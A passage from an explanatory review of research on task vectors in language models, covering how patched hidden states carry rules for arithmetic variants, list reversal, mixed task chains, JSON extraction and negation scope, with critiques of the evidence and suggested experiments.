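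These heads are in layers 25 to 39 of Gemma's 42, which would cause trouble for an ordinary task vector. As with the label lookup in Qwen3 4B, a hidden state copied from the middle of the model would come too early, and one copied after these layers would come too late. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31 of 32, and none is among the ten that Todd and colleagues' method ranks highest. So the usual procedures could miss the added step even though the model has inferred it correctly.

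Base-8 addition shows what happens when the inference itself fails. In base 8, the digits run from 0 to 7, so 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. Compared with ordinary addition, the answer needs no change if the last digits add up to less than 8. If they add up to 8 or 9, both digits of the answer change, and if they add up to 10 or more, only the last digit does. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 32 demonstrations and tested each case 100 times:

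| Sum of the last digits | Change needed | Times Gemma made exactly that change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | None | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | Both digits | 16 |
| 10 or more | Last digit only | 14 |

On base 8 problems, Gemma mostly kept the ordinary answer, which is right only when the answer needs no change. Its overall accuracy could still look respectable if many of the problems were of this kind. A low score with a task vector would not show whether a vector can carry the rule, because the model had not learned the rule from its demonstrations.

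### Calculation or inference?

A task can require calculation and still be condensed into a single vector. The later layers of Llama 3 8B can add a constant from the vector to a number from the query almost as reliably as when the demonstrations are in the prompt. The model doesn't need a vector for ordinary addition, so Zheng and colleagues' result can't show that one vector is too small for arithmetic.

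Inferring the rule is the harder part in several of these tasks. Gemma mostly fails to infer the conditions for base 8. Llama 3.2 3B infers a hidden constant, but with errors that averaging can reduce. In off-by-one addition, however, Gemma infers the extra step well enough but applies it in layers that the standard procedure doesn't capture. Of these failures, only the one in base 8 would remain even if researchers extracted the vector from a few-shot run as well as possible.

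These results don't extend directly to counting. In hidden-constant addition, the query contains one number, which the model can retrieve at the last token after the vector supplies the constant. To count the colours in a list, the model has to combine information from several words, and it may need to do this while processing them. Adding a constant is more like picking the next letter of the alphabet, where one vector also works well.

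Off-by-one addition is the most useful case to test next. Researchers could average the outputs of Gemma's late heads over many off-by-one prompts, add the resulting vector to a bare "3+3=", and measure how often the model answers 7. They would need to test sums left out of the average and try adding the vector at each layer. If accuracy came close to 86%, one vector would be enough for an unfamiliar rule as well as for a constant. If accuracy stayed low but rose when the head outputs came from prompts with the same sum, those outputs would contain particular answers instead of a general instruction to add one.

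## Do lists and structured outputs need a different vector for each part?

Most of the tasks so far have one-token answers. Reversing "donut, sad, who" takes at least five tokens, because the model must write three words and two commas. It generates the tokens one at a time, running all its layers for each one. The usual procedure patches only one hidden state, at the last token before the answer, so the vector directly affects only the first word.

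The model predicts the second word at the comma after the first, and the patch doesn't directly change the hidden state at that comma. The vector can still influence the prediction, because the comma can attend to the patched token in the layers above the insertion point. But the model may never have learned to get the task from that token. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the comma can attend to the demonstrations instead, including the commas at the same place in earlier answers.

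The model can also infer the task from the words it has already written. For example, if the task is to give the antonyms of "fall, everybody, intact", then once the model has written "rise", the text contains a worked example, and the model might continue correctly without the vector. Correct later words are therefore weak evidence that the vector is still affecting the output. The right baseline for a later word is the model's accuracy on that word given the correct earlier words but no vector.

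### Rearranging and choosing words

Li and colleagues tested ten tasks with longer answers on the same Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models as before. They inserted one vector at the final colon, scored each part of the answer separately and averaged the scores. Two tasks repeat a simple task three times (giving antonyms, and naming the company behind a product), and two require every word except the colour or the fruit. The table shows the other six. Its last column gives the score a model would get by copying the list from its first word, if the scoring compares words position by position.

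| Task | Query | Answer | Score for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last of three | white, house, wallet | white, wallet | 1/2 |
| First, middle and last of five | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive | dolphin, curtain, intuitive | 1/3 |
| Reverse three | donut, sad, who | who, sad, donut | 1/3 |
| Reverse five | she, honest, out, test, frog | frog, test, out, honest, she | 1/5 |
| Shift three | piano, cougar, jackfruit | cougar, jackfruit, piano | 0 |
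| Shift five | agreeable, flamingo, short, around, jovial | flamingo, short, around, jovial, agreeable | 0 |

Vectors restored much less accuracy on tasks with long answers than on tasks with short ones, and on many of the long-answer tasks accuracy fell with each successive word. The same decline appeared in Qwen3. Li and colleagues plot the accuracy at each position but don't give the values, so the size of each drop is uncertain, though the tasks clearly differ.

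When the task was to choose the first, middle and last of five words, a single vector restored only the first word. On reversing and shifting, it still helped somewhat after the first word, even though reversal looks more complicated than choosing three words.

The result for choosing three words is ambiguous, because a vector that conveyed only "copy the list" would also get the first word right and the others wrong. Checking the wrong answers could settle this. If the second word was usually "beyond" instead of "curtain", the model was copying, and the vector may not have contained even the first part of the rule.

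Shifting a list also requires the rule only for the first word, "flamingo", and the last, "agreeable". The three words between them stay in their original order, and language models are good at continuing a sequence they have already seen. In reversal, every step goes against the original order, so lasting accuracy there is better evidence that the model is still using the task. The most useful word to check is the second word of a five-word list. In a three-word list, the second word is the same whether the model reverses the list or copies it.

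The failure in Nadaf's test of spelling words backwards could have come from difficulty accessing the letters inside a word or from having to keep following the rule. The partial success on reversal makes letter access a somewhat more likely cause, because models can evidently follow a reversing rule for more than one step, at least with whole words.

The vectors for list tasks may be less distinct from one another than those for other tasks. Li and colleagues' classifiers identified all the single-answer tasks from the state at the final colon, but were right only 75% to 81% of the time on list tasks, which is still far above chance. When the researchers kept only the 20 directions along which these states varied most, accuracy fell to 35% on list tasks but stayed at 99% or higher on the others. The difference between reversing a list and shifting it therefore seems to be a small part of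 the state.

### Reversing digits, and sorting

A forum post, *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs*, describes a single trial of digit reversal in Llama 2. Given only "4 5 6 to 6", the model continued with "7 8". The experimenter then took a vector from layer 14 at the end of the prompt "1 2 3 to 3 2 1, 5 6 7 to 7", which the model would have continued with "6 5". With that vector inserted, the model continued the first prompt correctly, with "5 4".

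The patch didn't simply transfer the earlier answer, since "6 5" would have been wrong here. A single insertion also affected two digits. But the bare prompt already contained the first digit of the answer, so the vector never had to start the reversal. The digits are also consecutive, so "count down from 6" gives the same result as "reverse the list", and naming the previous item in a sequence is a task that often transfers well. The two rules would give different results on a prompt such as "4 9 2 to 2".

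The experimenter also applied the logit lens to the output of the attention step at layer 15 and found the word "reverse", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Subtracting that word's vector did not change the answer. The model had apparently identified the task in some form, but the part corresponding to the English word did not cause it to reverse the digits.

None of these studies tests sorting a list. The closest tasks are in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025), whose 57 tasks include choosing the alphabetically first or last word from a list of three or five. Choosing the alphabetically first word is one step of sorting. The older models that Todd and colleagues tested could not do a similar task even with demonstrations.

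Sorting would be a harder test of whether a vector's effect lasts. The model has to compare all the remaining words again at every step, while in reversal it can find each next word beside the one it has just used. Newer models can sort lists from demonstrations, so the experiment should now be possible.

### Chains of different tasks

Li and colleagues also built six mixed tasks that require a different operation on each item in the query. One asks for a French translation of the first word and an antonym of the second, so "liberal, continue" becomes "libéral, stop". Three of the mixed tasks combine two tasks, and the other three combine three. In all the models, the vector strongly supported the first task but did not carry over to the rest. Function vectors in Qwen3 had a similarly narrow effect.

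Repeated tasks did better, possibly because their earlier answers are more helpful. Another antonym is the obvious answer after "rise", but after "libéral" the obvious answer is a French word, when the correct one is an English antonym. If the first answer misleads the model in this way, many of its wrong second answers should be French translations of "continue". Mixed tasks are therefore a cleaner test of the vector, because the earlier answers give little help and may do harm.

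The colon's state does carry some information about the later tasks. The same classifiers perfectly identified chains such as antonym followed by company, so the state differs between chains. Li and colleagues also found that the vector for a simple task can differ depending on whether the task stands alone or begins a longer answer. They suggest that this difference may help activate the later tasks in a few-shot run, without being enough to start them in a bare prompt.

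To find where the later tasks take shape, the researchers turned to the commas inside the answer:

1. They saved hidden states from prompts with eight demonstrations, both at the final colon and at the commas that come before the second and third answers.
2. They let the model begin its answer to a bare prompt. When it reached a comma, they overwrote that comma's state with either the colon's state or the matching comma's state.
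3. They measured accuracy on the next answer, and separately on any answer after that.

The table gives accuracy on the answer right after the patched comma, averaged over the mixed tasks.

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.004 | 0.455 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.004 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.003 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.001 | 0.293 |
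| Qwen3 14B | 0.004 | 0.248 |

The comma's state restored part of the next task in every model. It probably did not do this by carrying over an old answer, because an antonym or a translation from another query would almost always be wrong. Company names are an exception, since many products share an answer such as Apple. The effect was again narrow, as a patched comma hardly helped with any later answer, where accuracy was at most 0.016.

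The colon's failure is less informative than it looks because it could have either of two causes. If the colon's state conveys the first task in the chain, inserting it at a comma should make the model repeat that task and give a wrong answer. The state may also work poorly at a comma because it comes from a different kind of token. Inserting an ordinary antonym vector at the comma before an antonym would show whether a colon's state can work there.

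Even patching the matching comma restored less accuracy than an ordinary vector does for a single task. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may need information from both the colon and the comma. Patching both at once would be an easy test to add. If accuracy rose to the single-task level, that would support the view that the task is spread over several tokens.

One vector may still be large enough for a chain of tasks. During few-shot prompting, the demonstrations remain visible while the model writes, so storing the second task early would help little. Li and colleagues speculate that training may favour setting up each task only when the model is about to perform it, to avoid wasting capacity. A vector trained by gradient descent might behave differently. Kuratov and colleagues' trained vectors could guide a model through more than a thousand tokens, although they were placed before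 the text. Training a single vector at the colon to produce "libéral, stop" would test whether models need a separate vector for each task or merely tend to form one.

The position of the inserted vectors matters as well as their number. When *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* inserted several vectors at the arrows of the demonstrations and the query, they added little. Li and colleagues insert their comma states inside the answer, where the next task begins.

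### Three thousand everyday tasks

Tikhonov and colleagues looked at a much wider range of outputs. They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs, and used two Qwen models to select suitable instructions and write 30 examples for each. This gave them 3,096 tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, classifying a topic or translating a document. They tested Llama 3 8B ten times on each task, each time with seven demonstrations in the prompt and one held-out example.

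Many of these tasks have no single correct answer, so another language model marked each response from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. Across 1,000 of the tasks, the average correctness mark was highest when the vector came from layer 15, but was still below 3. Scores for classifying, converting and analysing improved noticeably at that layer, while scores for editing and describing were about the same at every layer.

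Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. The judge was instructed to give a high format mark to any label, even a wrong one, so some gap was likely. Still, the gap fits the earlier finding that a vector may convey the kind of answer to give without the rule for choosing it. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may represent that the answer must be A, B, C or D, but not what each option stands for.

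Some of their examples show that one vector can be enough for a long output. With one vector inserted, the model translated a full English sentence into French: "Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique." The translation was good except that it used "livre" (book) for "novel". All the tokens in the translation follow the same instruction, and after the first few words the text itself shows that the answer should be in French.

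The tasks that failed have a different structure. One turns "Banana, Pen, Shark" into "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal". With the vector, the model only listed the three items again in various orders. Another labels each word of a sentence with its part of speech, and the model repeated the sentence unchanged. In both tasks, a correct answer also begins by copying from the input. The vector may have helped with that first step, or the model may have copied as it does without a vector. Either way, the model didn't switch from copying to labelling at the second step.

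These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is. The marks also depend on the judge, which Tikhonov and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. To look more closely at answers with separate parts, they used a task they could score exactly.

### Filling in a record

In this task, Llama 3 8B reads a car advertisement and extracts three details in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. For an advertisement that mentions a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney, the correct output is:

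{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

Every answer has the keys "color", "city" and "model" in that order, while the values depend on the advertisement. Tikhonov and colleagues compared three conditions on 100 pairs of a few-shot prompt and a test advertisement. In the first, they inserted nothing, and in the second, they patched the state of the arrow before the answer, as usual. In the third, they patched each relevant token of the new answer with the state of the corresponding token from the last demonstration's answer. To get the colour, for instance, they used the state of the colon and quotation marks that follow "color". The table gives the average probability of the correct next token.

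| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key: color | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Key: city | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Key: model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference anywhere. The model must have been given the correct earlier tokens when it predicted each new one. Without a vector, it gave the key "city" a probability near zero, and it could hardly have reached 0.54 for the city itself without seeing that key. So the first column is close to the baseline that a long answer needs, and it shows how much the earlier text can contribute by itself.

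The results for the keys are weak evidence of whether the model can apply a task. In the demonstration, the state before "color" already encoded "color" as the next word. Copying that state into a new run may just transfer the word, which is always correct because the key never changes. A dummy query normally prevents this problem, but it can't when every query has the same answer.

The values are better evidence. If the last demonstration describes a green car in Berlin and the new advertisement describes a red car in Sydney, an answer transferred from the demonstration would be wrong. Yet the probability of the right colour rose from 0.02 to 0.61 and that of the right city from 0.54 to 0.93, so the later layers must usually have taken the value from the new advertisement. Some pairs of cars could share a colour or city by chance. This is unlikely to explain such large increases, but leaving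 out those pairs would rule it out.

The contribution of the extra vectors is less clear. When the model has to name the colour, the text already contains the key "color", which identifies the detail to extract. The low baseline of 0.02 may therefore reflect uncertainty about the form of the answer, such as whether to write "red", "Red" or a colour code. If so, the inserted state could raise the score mainly by conveying the expected form. The researchers could check this by accepting any correct description of the colour, whatever its form.

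The single vector may also have been a poor one. Tikhonov and colleagues show one advertisement in detail. They took the state of the last demonstration's arrow and every state from its answer, and inserted each one at every token of the new answer. The arrow's state did not even make the model open the record with a bracket. At later tokens, it never produced the right next token, even where the model would have been right without a patch. It is therefore hard to conclude from this test that a working vector would have covered only the first part. The usual search for the best layer might have helped, since layer 15 was chosen for its average performance on other tasks.

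The same example shows that the states are specific to their positions. The state just before the demonstrated colour made the model give the new car's colour, but the states just before the city and the model name did not, although all three tokens look the same in the text. Tikhonov and colleagues also note that the first state to work came from the opening bracket, right before the first key, not from the arrow. This agrees with Li and colleagues' comma results, in which the useful state also appeared shortly before the model needed it.

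### Finding what a negation covers

A sentence with "not" in it offers a way to vary the length of the answer while keeping the question the same. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on sentences from online reviews. In one task the model names the negating word, which is always "not", "no" or "n't". In the other it finds the scope, meaning the part of the sentence that the negation affects. For "I do not call customer service often", the model could express the scope in several ways:

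- by extracting the words "not call customer service often"
- by repeating the sentence with the scope in square brackets
- by giving only the last word of the scope, "often"

The vectors seemed to work well for finding the negating word but poorly for finding its scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto counted only sentences that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. On these, the vectors restored up to about 90% of answers about the negating word in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. They restored between 0% and 50% of answers about scope.

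Two details suggest that the length of the answer didn't cause this failure. First, scope was also difficult when the answer was a single word. Second, when the answer had several tokens, the researchers added the function vector at every one, so the failure can't be explained by the effect of a single insertion fading. They added the same vector each time, though, so the result doesn't rule out a need for different vectors at different points.

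The few-shot accuracies show how much the models had learned in the first place. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a fixed rule that requires no understanding of the sentence. The rule is to answer "not" for the negating word, everything from the negating word onwards for the first two scope formats, and the sentence's last word for the third.

| Task | GPT-J, few-shot | Qwen3 4B, few-shot | Fixed rule |
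|---|---|---|---|
| Name the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Extract the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the scope's last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |

On the task of finding the negating word, always answering "not" would have beaten both models. If most of their correct answers were "not", a vector could score 80% or 90% by making the model produce that one word. The vector's success is therefore weak evidence that it carried a rule for finding negations. Scores on only the sentences negated with "no" or "n't" would be more informative.

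On the single-word scope format, both models did much worse with demonstrations than the fixed rule did, so they had barely learned the task. The vector's failure there is therefore not evidence that the rule is hard for a vector to carry. Qwen3 on the other two scope formats is a fairer test, because with demonstrations it clearly beat the fixed rule.

Overwriting the state worked better than adding a function vector on the scope tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that overwriting can remove earlier results that an added vector can't correct. The concern with counting was that overwriting destroys results the model needs. For scope, the model may be able to retrieve the necessary information from the sentence again, so losing those results would do little harm.
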